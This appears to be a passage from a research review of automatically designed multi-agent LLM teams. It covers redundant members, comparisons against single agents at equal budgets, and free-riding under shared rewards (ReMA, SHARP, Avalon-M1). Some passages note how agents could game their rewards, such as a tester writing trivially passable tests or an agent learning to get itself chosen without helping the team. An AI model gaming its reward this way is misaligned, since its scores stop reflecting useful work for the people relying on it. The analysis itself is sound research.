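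The first explanation carries over to teams if the designer model adds members more readily than it removes them. Say it adds a useless member in 30% of its proposals and removes one in 10%, and the program keeps whichever of parent and child scores higher. Without a charge, both kinds of change survive half the time. The team then grows by

$$0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.1$$

members per proposal, or three useless members after 30 proposals.

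A small penalty for each member does little to stop teams from accumulating useless members. If each team answers 100 separate questions at about 50% accuracy, the smaller team wins only 56% of the time under a penalty of one point per member, and the team still gains 2.3 useless members in 30 proposals. Stopping the growth would take a penalty of about 4.8 points per member.

A penalty that high also removes useful members. The three independent voters at the start score 78.4% together and 70% each alone, so a single agent beats them once the penalty exceeds 4.2 points per member. A critic that adds two points would also be removed. Using more test questions works better because it reduces the noise that hides the penalty's effect. With 1,600 questions per team, a penalty of 1.2 points per member would stop teams from growing without removing the three voters.

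The score's penalty for a useless part may not match what that part costs the user. In one example from *SHarP* (2026), which prunes the tools and instructions around an agent, removing unused modules cut the total token cost by 32% without changing the number of steps, because the agent had been reading their descriptions at every call. Removing the wrong part can raise costs. Without the tool for submitting its answer, one agent found an answer but couldn't end the run normally.

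Some systems limit what a search may delete. SERO, the method in *Roles with Rails* (2026), ranks members by estimated credit, but doesn't delete a validator, a protected final role, or the last member with a required capability on the basis of a noisy estimate. Both this rule and the one Cemri and colleagues recommend would have kept the tester that their search deleted, but SERO's rule can also protect a validator that does nothing useful. Shapley values wouldn't reliably identify redundant members either, since they can give a redundant copy substantial credit.

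## Whether the searched team beats a single agent on the same budget

A team may be unnecessary even if none of its members is redundant. If one agent scores as well with the same resources, dividing the work among members doesn't improve the score, however different their jobs are. Testing this requires comparing the team with a single agent allowed the same resources, because a team with ten times the tokens may win only by making more attempts. Comparisons among teams can't answer the question, even across the 28,568 designs that Cadet and colleagues analysed.

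### One model playing every member

Most searched teams run on one base model, and their members differ only in prompts, tools and place in the team. Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* that a single agent can reproduce such a team by switching prompts within one conversation. For the mathematics team, the model would respond to the first solver's prompt, then the second solver's, and finally the verifier's.

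Their proof has three conditions:

- Tools always respond to the same input in the same way.
- The rule that picks the next member depends only on the messages and tool results so far.
- The model writes without randomness, or both versions use the same random draws.

Both versions start with the same question. Suppose they still have the same history $h_{t-1}$ after $t-1$ steps. The rule then picks the same member $i_t$ in both, and both draw the next message from the same distribution:

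$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$$

Here $b$ is the base model and $p_{i_t}$ the member's prompt. The tools also return the same results, so the histories still match after step $t$, and by induction they match to the end. (Independent random draws would give the two versions the same distribution of histories too, so the third condition is stricter than it needs to be.)

The proof assumes that every member reads the whole history. In the mathematics team, however, the second solver doesn't see the first solver's work, so an exact imitation would have to hide it. The procedure that Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues tested instead adds each new prompt to the end of the conversation and leaves everything earlier visible, so the second solver can copy the first one's mistake.

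Keeping the history visible is also what saves computation. When a model reads a text, it calculates intermediate results for every token, and it can store these in a KV cache (for "key-value") and reuse them. Let $L_t$ be the length of the text that the model needs at step $t$, and $\Delta L_t$ the part added since the previous step. The reading costs are then

$$C_{\text{team}} \propto \sum_t L_t, \qquad C_{\text{single}} \propto \sum_t \Delta L_t$$

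and the cost of writing is the same for both. Take a question of 1,000 tokens and three members that each read everything so far and write 500 tokens. Separate agents process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 4,500 tokens of input, while a single conversation processes 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000. The less the members' texts overlap, the smaller the saving.

In these tests, Claude 4 Sonnet designed the teams and GPT-4o mini ran them. Across six benchmarks, AFlow's teams averaged 78.9 with separate agents and 77.7 in one conversation. OneFlow, a variant of AFlow in which a second model makes each proposed design cheaper, averaged 79.0 with separate agents and 79.4 in one conversation. A single conversation therefore nearly matched the teams overall, but on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, AFlow's score fell from 72.1 to 68.4, far more than the variation between runs.

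The estimated total cost fell by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow. The researchers could access GPT-4o mini only through an online service, so they calculated what an ideal cache would save. They also ran Qwen-3 8B with a real cache and found little change in speed. AFlow's team took 55.0 seconds per problem with separate calls and 53.5 seconds in one conversation, while OneFlow's took 4.3 seconds with separate calls and 4.8 seconds in one conversation.

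The single agent in these tests still follows a plan found by search and uses the team members' prompts in their original order. With OneFlow's plan it averaged 79.4, compared with 75.3 for the same model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. The steps therefore seem to help, even if separate agents aren't needed to carry them out. The tests don't show that one general prompt could replace all the jobs.

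A single model can't reproduce a team whose members run on different models. In a pilot, teams that AFlow designed by combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 79.5, while OneFlow's all-Haiku teams averaged 80.4, so mixing the models brought no clear benefit here. A single conversation also can't do work in parallel. Three solvers that need 30 seconds each can all finish in 30 seconds, but one agent playing all three needs 90. Nor can a single conversation give each member a separate context, which keeps one member's mistakes out of another's reasoning and leaves each with less to read.

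### Whether passing messages loses information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a more general argument against teams. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's members produce from it. Processing $C$ can't add information about $Y$, so

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

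where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of $C$ would therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages.

Real models are imperfect readers that overlook details in long or noisy texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a short, well-chosen message may then be more useful than the full text. The inequality also leaves out the computation needed to find an answer. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so a solver needs more computation, not more information. The verifier in the mathematics team reads the question as well as the solutions, so it doesn't depend on the messages alone.

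The experiments gave single agents and five kinds of hand-made team the same limit on thinking tokens, which are spent on intermediate reasoning. The questions required combining several facts. With a limit of 100 tokens, debating teams averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. With 500 tokens, the averages were 38.0% and 39.0%, and at higher limits the single agent remained best or statistically tied for best. The limit doesn't cover the prompts and messages that team members read, which favours the teams. It was also unreliable for the two Gemini models, whose visible reasoning often stopped well short of the limit when a single agent used them.

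### Searched teams against a vote

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared six programs that design teams automatically, including Meta Agent Search and AFlow, with a majority vote over five answers from one model. Across science questions, hard mathematics, software repair and web research, the vote usually scored higher, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The budgets weren't equal, but where the vote won at a lower cost, raising its budget to match the team's would be unlikely to reverse the result.

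Teams clearly gained only on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and only with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a complex team needs a capable model to run it.

The researchers also built a task to suit a team. Given long tables of share prices and a list of investors, the system must find which investor reached a certain profit first or last. The calculations for different investors can run in parallel, and each needs only a small part of the tables. The vote still beat the automatically designed teams. A team the researchers designed by hand beat both, except with GPT-4o. In that team, one member found the relevant prices, another did the calculations, and ordinary code handed out the work and compared the results. This shows that a team can beat a single agent when the division of labour fits the problem, and that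 the searches failed to find such a division. But the same people wrote the problems and designed this team, so the team had the structure of the task built in.

### Six designs against one controller

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published team designs with a single controller. All seven used GPT-4.1 and the same tools on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, three times over. (The controller could call a helper for web searches, so even this "single agent" was not always alone.)

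| Design | How it works | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single controller | One agent with tools | 76.7 | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | Evolves the agents' prompts | 79.7 | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | Agents in set roles discuss the answer | 74.9 | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents debate candidate answers | 74.7 | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A planner passes tasks to executors | 69.3 | 8,700 |
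| CAMEL | Agents in set roles work by conversation | 68.6 | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | Agents exchange messages in a conversation | 67.9 | 11,600 |

The designs had the same limits on steps per agent run, but no shared token budget. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the controller, so their low scores don't show how they would do with an equal number. ChatEval and LLM-Debate scored lower than the controller even though they used more tokens.

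EvoAgent led in all three runs, and extra tokens don't explain its lead. Nearly two-thirds of its additional correct answers came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, where it scored 94.6% to the controller's 78.3% and used a third fewer tokens. On competition mathematics, it used three times as many tokens as the controller and scored 4.9 points lower.

The ranking changed on GAIA's 165 research tasks. With GPT-4.1, Jarvis solved 46.7% using fewer tokens than the controller, which solved 37.6%. EvoAgent solved 36.4% and used more than three times as many tokens as the controller. With Qwen3-32B, the controller beat every team. Each GAIA result comes from one run, and Jarvis's nine-point lead is less than two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

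ChatEval did poorly partly because its discussions turned right answers into wrong ones. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems. The team changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to right ones.

### Teams that don't follow their best member

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied such discussions in teams without assigned roles. Four different models each answered a question, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. The paper reports that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, but it picks the best member separately for each question, so this baseline is right whenever any member is right. The gap to the best single model is much smaller.

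| Accuracy (%) | Team | Team told whom to trust | Best single model | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

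With 100 questions per benchmark, only the gap in mathematics is clearly larger than noise. The teams still gained nothing from making many more model calls. When the researchers told a team which member was most expert on each question, it beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. That hint depends on knowing which members answer correctly, and this information wouldn't be available in real use.

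A second set of experiments does compare teams against a fixed best member. Teams of older, small models ranked items by their usefulness for survival, and one member of each team, the expert, had specialists' reasons for the correct order. On a task about a yacht fire, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's alone, and 59% larger when the other members knew who the expert was. Errors grew as team size rose from two to eight. On two of the three survival tasks, teams also did worse the more often non-experts proposed a compromise instead of deferring to the expert.

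These experiments involve no search, and a searched design doesn't have to settle disagreements by discussion. In EvoMAS's logic example, the aggregator overrode the majority. Still, the results suggest that adding a good member may not raise the score because the team may compromise with the other members and lose the right answer.

### EvoMAS at an equal number of tokens

The best evidence for searched teams comes from EvoMAS. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues gave single agents about as many tokens as their evolved teams used. In some runs, they restarted the agent until it had used up the budget (looping). In others, they ran it $N$ times independently and had EvoMAS's judge model pick a solution (best-of-$N$).

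| Method | Tokens per problem | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | | |
| Single agent, one run | 2.3 million | 33.6 |
| Single agent, looping | 29 million | 33.6 |
| Single agent, best of 6 | 24 million | 37.0 |
| Single agent, best of 10 | 40 million | 37.8 |
| EvoMAS | 29 million | 42.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | | |
| Single agent, one run | 2.7 million | 70.4 |
| Single agent, looping | 31 million | 71.4 |
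| EvoMAS | 31 million | 79.1 |

The looping agent is a weak baseline. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using twelve times the tokens did not improve its score. This is strange, because Hu and colleagues say they scored the loop by pass@N, which normally counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Best of 10 is a better control, and EvoMAS's lead over it is 4.9 points rather than 9.1, although best of 10 used more tokens than EvoMAS. EvoMAS also used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to design the team.

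Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no such help, but Hu and colleagues report no best-of-$N$ result for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they report EvoMAS's score with this model as 72.2% instead of 79.1%. If the lower figure applies to the same test, EvoMAS leads the looping agent by 0.8 points.

Another advantage of EvoMAS that doesn't depend on having several agents is that it learns from earlier problems, which accounted for most of its gain on BBEH-Mini. Hu and colleagues left this learning on in the budget-matched tests, so the lead on software problems could come from it as much as from using several agents.

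### Whether the cost of the search counts

| Comparison | What was equal | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues | Base model, prompts and order of work | Left out (20 rounds of design and testing) |
| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | No search |
| Jwalapuram and colleagues | Base model | Included |
| Fu and colleagues | Base model, tools and step limits | Only EvoAgent searches, and its recorded calls count |
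| Pappu and colleagues | Questions and available models | No search |
| Hu and colleagues | Approximate tokens per problem | Included |

Leaving the search out of the budget matters less when the team goes on to answer more questions, as in El and colleagues' break-even calculation. EvoMAS used many tokens on every problem, but only about 8% of them went to the designer model. The rest went to running and judging the teams.

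### Where the results disagree

The evidence on the older search programs is largely consistent. In Hu and colleagues' own tests on SWE-bench Verified, Meta Agent Search scored 4 to 17 points below a single agent with all three models they tried. That agrees with the results of Jwalapuram and colleagues, who didn't test EvoMAS. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether EvoMAS does something its predecessors don't. EvoMAS adapts the team to each problem, gives its members tools and learns from earlier problems, and any of these could account for its lead.

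The kind of task explains some of the other differences. EvoAgent's largest gain in Fu and colleagues' tests was on BIG-Bench Hard. In Hu and colleagues' tests it was on BBEH, the harder successor to that benchmark, where EvoAgent beat a single agent by 6 to 15 points. The two groups got these similar results with different models, although only Fu and colleagues report the tokens used. Long programming tasks also seem to suit teams, since the supervisor-led team in *Evolving Agent Teams* beat a single agent on an equal token budget. But the task isn't the whole explanation, because the vote won on software repair in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests.

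The comparison also depends on the quality of the baseline. In tests by Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, a vote over five answers scored 37.7% on competition mathematics, while a single answer scored 50.9%. Voting normally helps on such problems, as it did for MASS, so something probably went wrong with that vote. A searched team looks much better against a baseline like this than against the one Jwalapuram and colleagues used.

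The underlying model's effect on how teams compare with single agents remains unexplained. Jwalapuram and colleagues saw gains only with their strongest models, and on GAIA several teams beat the controller with GPT-4.1 but none did with Qwen3-32B. Tran and Kiela, however, cite research in which teams mainly helped weaker models.

The missing control is a single agent evolved with the same designer model, judge, memory and token budget as the team. Hu and colleagues came close in an EvoMAS test on BBEH-Mini, where they started the search from a single-agent design that should have stayed a single agent under their mutation and crossover rules. Evolution raised its accuracy from 36.6% to 40.7%. A search from the usual three teams finished 8.4 points higher, but the best of those teams started 6.3 points ahead, and Hu and colleagues don't report how many tokens the evolved single agent used.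 Repeating the test with equal tokens would show how much of the lead comes from having several members.

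## Whether members free-ride on the team's score

In the mildest form of free-riding, a useless member stays in a successful team but is copied no more often than its teammates. Meta Agent Search's best ARC design, for example, included two experts whose comments no other member received. They stayed because the design as a whole scored well, and each copy of the design contains one copy of every member. Free-riding is stronger when a search copies the useless member more often than its working teammates, or when training teaches a member to do less.

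A member that adds nothing to the current score may not be free-riding. In the kernel-writing team that Cao and colleagues describe, the debugger only confirmed a dead end, but that finding could keep later teams from trying the same thing.

### Selection between teams and within them

Biologists separate the two forms with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. Its application here to language-model teams is an inference from how the search programs copy designs, and no experiment has confirmed it. For teams of equal size, the two-level version is

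$$\bar{W}\,\Delta\bar{P} = \operatorname{Cov}(W_k, P_k) + \operatorname{E}[W_k\,\Delta P_k]$$

$P_k$ is the share of idlers in team $k$, and $W_k$ is the number of copies the team leaves. $\bar{W}$ is the average number of copies per team, and $\Delta\bar{P}$ is the change in the idlers' share of all members. The covariance measures selection between teams, and is negative when teams with more idlers leave fewer copies. The last term measures change within teams, where $\Delta P_k$ is the change in the idlers' share from team $k$ to its copies.

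Suppose a program starts with equal numbers of two kinds of four-member team. Team A has no idlers and scores 0.8. Team B has two idlers and scores 0.6. Idlers therefore make up 25% of all members. If the program copies whole teams in proportion to their scores, it makes 80 copies of A for every 60 of B. Those 140 teams have 560 members, of whom 120 are idlers, so the idlers' share falls to 21.4%.

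Now suppose the program still makes 60 copies of B but copies its idlers twice as often as its workers. Two-thirds of the members in B's copies are then idlers, so idlers make up 160 of the 560 members, or 28.6%. The idlers spread even though they make their team worse.

| How the program copies | Effect between teams (points) | Effect within teams (points) | Idlers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
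| Whole teams, by score | −3.6 | 0 | 21.4% |
| The same, but B's idlers twice as often as its workers | −3.6 | +7.1 | 28.6% |
| Whole teams, but B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.6 | +3.6 | 0 | 28.6% |

A rising share of idlers isn't enough to identify the stronger form, as the last row shows. Here the idlers have no advantage over their teammates. They spread because something else in team B, perhaps an excellent verifier, makes it score well. This hitchhiking can end once the search finds a version of B without the idlers that scores higher.

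In the second row, the idlers' overall share grows only if the program copies them more than 1.4 times as often as the workers. Even then, the growth may not last. If team B's score keeps falling linearly as its idlers multiply, their overall share drops to 26.7% in the next round and 20.5% in the one after, because team A outcompetes B. Idlers do better when members move between teams. If the program pools all the members and draws new teams at random, the teams become more alike, which weakens selection between teams but preserves the idlers' advantage within them.

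### What the search programs copy

When a program copies a whole design, it copies every member once, so the within-team term is zero. Meta Agent Search and AFlow don't copy members separately, so an idle member can spread with a successful team, but it can't be copied more often than its teammates.

The designer model's edits can still change the idlers' share, and these changes also enter the equation's within-team term. The term becomes positive if the designer model adds useless members more often than it removes them, and negative if it reads the logs and deletes idlers. Neither case involves a member that gains by leaving work to others, so an experimenter would have to measure edits and copying separately.

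Crossover can make copying unequal again. In EvoMAS, the designer model can fill each position in a child from either parent, so some members of a parent may be copied into the child while others aren't. If the model can identify from the logs which members did the work, it will favour them over idlers. But if it chooses prompts by how impressive they sound, a well-written prompt for a useless member could spread.

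A member that does little also makes few visible mistakes. EvoMAS's mutation step targets the most damaging fault in a log, so it may rewrite a hardworking member that made an error and leave an idle one unchanged. This would protect the idle member but would not give it extra copies.

An agent that is reused across teams can get a good record from its teammates' work. EVOCHAMBER gives the three members of a team the same reward and later copies some of the agents with the best records. If two agents always work in teams that succeed 80% of the time, their estimated competence approaches 0.8 whether or not both contribute. An agent that contributes nothing but has strong teammates could therefore get a better record than one that contributes but has weak teammates. Choosing the free-riding agent as leader may reveal the problem, if its teams then fail more often. In EvoTeam, where a language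 model recruits members from a library, the risk depends on whether the right agent is credited in the records. EvoAgent doesn't use a team score to choose members, so they can't free-ride in this way.

The comparison with biology is weakest on the benefit of doing less. An animal that doesn't help can use the energy it saves to reproduce, whereas a prompt saves nothing it could use to get copied. Idleness itself helps a prompt spread only if the copying rule favours something that goes with it, such as low compute use or few recorded errors. An experimenter could test for this by identifying idle members with deletion tests, then counting how many copies of them and of their working teammates appear in later designs.

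### How one member of a trained pair stopped working

Most of the direct evidence on free-riding comes from training the weights of the models in a fixed team, rather than from evolutionary search. After a successful run, training makes the messages in that run more likely. Training doesn't need to copy any member, because it can change a member's behaviour while leaving that member in the same place in the team.

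In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a two-agent system called ReMA. A planner (the paper's "meta-thinking agent") sets out the next step in solving a mathematics problem, and a reasoning agent carries it out. They take turns until they have an answer. Both agents use the same weights and differ only in their prompts. Every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

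After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank message, or summarized or copied what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do nearly all the work. To measure how much a step influenced the next one, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything the agent had written in that step and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next step changed.

The planner and the reasoning agent both had substantial influence before training. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. An instruction not to give trivial replies narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

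Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution. If the reasoning agent copies the plan, blocking its message may change little because the same content is still in the planner's message, so the test can't distinguish a useless message from a redundant one. A wrong message can also have high influence. The blank messages are therefore better evidence of idleness than a low influence score alone.

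Training clearly changed which agent did the work, but accuracy barely differed between these versions on the test where the researchers compared them. The untrained pair solved 75.0% of 500 mathematics problems. The ReMA-trained pair solved 74.4%, or three fewer problems, and the trained pair with the extra instruction solved 75.6%, six more than without it.

#### The cause in the training formula

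Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a division in the training formula. ReMA divides the credit for each turn by the number of turns in the run, $T$, to avoid favouring long conversations. Suppose two runs begin with the same plan and reach the right answer. In one, the reasoning agent says little and the pair finishes in two turns. In the other, it checks the work and the pair takes four. If a right answer is worth 1, each turn gets 1/2 in the short run and 1/4 in the long run. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards saying little than towards checking the work.

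Runs with blank or copied messages had fewer turns early in training, so this division could reinforce idleness. But the formula doesn't reward idleness itself, since a reasoning agent that solved the whole problem in one turn would receive the same advantage.

The argument also holds only for correct answers. Among wrong answers, the formula favours the longer run, although Zhang and colleagues write that it favours the shorter one because that run receives a smaller penalty. If a wrong answer is worth −1, each turn gets −1/2 in the shorter run and −1/4 in the longer one, so training discourages the shorter run more strongly. Training therefore pushes the pair towards fewer turns after successes and towards more after failures. Which effect is stronger depends on the runs, so the formula alone can't explain why the reasoning agent stopped working.

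#### The remedy

The repaired method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It no longer divides credit by the number of turns.
- It gives extra credit to steps that influence the next one. To make this estimate steadier, it groups steps that express similar ideas in different runs and averages their influence.
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and start again. The agent earns credit for a restart if hiding the old messages makes the model more confident in a right final answer or less confident in a wrong one.

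With the 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% over seven mathematics tests, ReMA averaged 52.0%, and a single agent trained with reinforcement learning averaged 55.1%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 62.5%, ReMA 57.2% and the single agent 58.1%. In Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence now grew during training. With the larger model, more than half of Dr. MAMR's lead over the single agent comes from two competitions with only 70 problems in total, where it solved six more problems than the single agent.

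Zhang and colleagues also removed each change in turn and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on four of the benchmarks.

| Training method | Average accuracy over four tests (%) |
|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0 |
| Single agent | 46.2 |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR, still dividing by the number of turns | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR, no credit for influence | 43.6 |
| Dr. MAMR, no restarts | 47.2 |

Even with the division by turns removed, a pair without credit for influence still did worse than the single agent, so the individual credit seems to have helped in its own right. Two of these tests are the small competitions, though, so the exact ranking of the changes is uncertain. More active pairs may also use more tokens, which could account for some of their lead over the single agent.

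### Paying members for their contributions

Influence on the next message is only a stand-in for what a member adds to the result. SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, compares results directly. A planner hands subtasks to workers, which search for information and report back. For each worker $m$ in a finished run $\tau$, the method calculates

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

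where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with that worker's part masked. The credit is 1 if the answer becomes wrong without the worker, −1 if it becomes right, and 0 if nothing changes. The paper presents this as an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is closer to leave-one-out removal, so two workers that find the same fact can both receive zero.

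The planner receives a share of its workers' average positive credit. Every agent also receives the team's reward and a reward for valid tool calls, so individual credit supplements the shared reward.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 over four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, a planner-and-worker method that uses only a shared reward, averaged 30.8, and a single trained agent averaged 27.9. The paper's headline gain of 14% over multi-agent systems is relative, and SHARP's lead over MATPO is 1.75 points. On MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.0% without individual credit, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both.

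The workers' usefulness changed little, which is the more relevant result for free-riding. SHARP counts a call to a worker as useful if it has positive credit and harmful if it has negative credit. The share of useful calls rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of harmful calls fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. More than four-fifths of calls made no difference, both before and after.

No worker in a failed run can count as useful by this measure, because masking a worker can't lower that run's score any further. So the result doesn't mean that four-fifths of the workers were idle. If about a third of runs succeed and calls are spread evenly across runs, at most a third of calls could count as useful, and the 13% that did would be roughly two-fifths of the calls in successful runs. Some of the other calls in those runs may have duplicated each other.

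Another option is to reward each member for its own job. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, add such a reward to the team's:

$$r_i = \alpha\, r_{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}$$

In a team with a coder and a tester, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder also receives a reward for its own code's pass rate, and the tester receives one for how often a known correct program passes the tests it writes. This makes it harder for the tester to free-ride on the coder's success, since invalid tests lower its own reward. But a test that every program passes would also earn the tester full reward. A local reward can therefore encourage a member to score well without helping the team, and to prevent this the tester's reward would also have to measure whether its tests catch faulty programs.

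### Whether a shared reward is enough

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that giving every agent the team's reward pushes each one, on average, in the direction that improves the team. An agent whose output never affects the result receives an average push of zero, so the shared reward gives it no reason either to work or to avoid work. The failure of ReMA therefore doesn't show that a shared reward teaches members to be idle. The difficulty with a shared reward is noise, because each agent's reward also depends on what all the others do.

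Ben-Gal and Tong show that rewarding only the agent whose answer the team uses can be worse. Suppose a router (a rule that picks one answer) chooses agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, and a right answer gets a reward of 1. Agent 1's contribution is how much the expected reward changes when agent 1 is available alongside agent 2.

| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Average pay to agent 1 if only the chosen agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
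|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 for replacing an equally good answer. If the router's choice depends on the answers, this rule can train an agent to get itself chosen even when that doesn't help the team.

A contribution signal avoids this by subtracting an estimate of the reward the team would have received without the agent. If that estimate doesn't depend on the agent's own output, the average update is the same as under a shared reward, so the signal can help only by reducing noise.

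In experiments on school mathematics problems, each agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with its own small set of trainable weights. With three agents, individual credit did not improve on a shared reward. Over seven repetitions, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points with the shared reward, and by 3.3 and 3.4 points with two forms of individual credit. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the first form of individual credit.

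Noise grows with the size of the team. For one role, a signal that measured an agent's contribution by removing the agent had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in teams of three, 15% in teams of six and 9% in teams of nine. Ben-Gal and Tong therefore trained teams of nine that included identical copies of some agents, and gave the copies different kinds of reward to compare the rewards within the same team.

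| Learning rate | Average gain, shared reward (points) | Average gain, individual credit (points) | Copies that collapsed, shared reward | Copies that collapsed, individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +4.9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +8.3 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The copy with individual credit beat the one with a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also learned best at twice the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. At still higher rates, both kinds of copy often collapsed, meaning they ended more than five points below an untrained agent.

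The nine agents answered independently, though, and the router picked one at random. No agent read another's work, so none could leave the task to a teammate as ReMA's reasoning agent did. The experiment shows that individual credit can speed up learning in a larger group, but it doesn't test whether such credit keeps agents from idling in a team that works together. Random routing also removed the bias in rewarding only the chosen agent. The contribution signal beat this simpler way of assigning credit in 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance.

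### A working organization without individual credit

*Avalon-M1*, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence that a team can learn without individual credit. Its teams have a lead agent, called the CEO, which can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on one 120-billion-parameter model, share files and write to a message board. Training gives the same credit to everything any member wrote during a run.

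Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, an organization with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points. The share of organizations in which one member reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%, and the share in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

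A time limit is one likely reason these teams kept working. Training stops each run after a set period and counts what the team has achieved by then. When specialists can work in parallel, an idle one reduces the amount of finished work and so lowers everyone's reward. In ReMA, by contrast, the agents took turns, and the training formula reinforced successful short runs more strongly. Shared reward can therefore favour different behaviour depending on what ends a run and how the training formula weights it.

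The number of agents may matter less than the amount of data. *Avalon-M1* runs 16 attempts at each task and combines 200 to 900 such groups in one update, which averages out much of the noise that Ben-Gal and Tong measured. The paper says its method needed these large batches and may not scale to hundreds of agents. It shows that individual credit isn't necessary at this size, but it didn't train the same organization with individual credit, so it doesn't show whether that would have made training faster.

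Nor does a better team score show that all eight specialists were useful. The effect of extra hires varied widely between tasks.

| Score (%) | One agent | Up to 2 specialists | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
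| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Pro, hard) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |

On professional work, each increase in the organization's size raised the score. On proofs and software repair, the largest organizations did worse than smaller ones, so at least some of the added members were redundant or got in the way. On the benchmarks where the eight-specialist organization beat a single agent, extra computation explains much of the gain. A single agent made to use as many output tokens recovered about four-fifths of it. The organization had a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a third of the time.

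Output per specialist also fell as teams grew. In long tasks, lines of code increased roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. Some specialists may have been idle, but they may also have spent time coordinating, or the task may have needed only so much code. The CEO also complicates the calculation because it adds to the output but isn't counted as a specialist.

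Training on a collective reward did not make the agents cooperate in every setting. In a public-goods game, each agent could keep its tokens or contribute them to a fund that benefited everyone, including agents that gave nothing. Agents contributed an average of 81% of their tokens at training step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Unlike the training tasks, the game gives agents separate payoffs. The results suggest that teamwork learned under a shared reward may not carry over to situations where agents can gain by free-riding.

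### Helpers hired for a bonus

*Avalon-M1* rewards the team's results but penalizes a CEO that hires fewer specialists than its budget allows, and the penalty grows with each unfilled place. The penalty is meant to make the model practise working in an organization, but it also means that hiring an unnecessary specialist can raise the reward. A large organization is therefore poor evidence that the work needed one.

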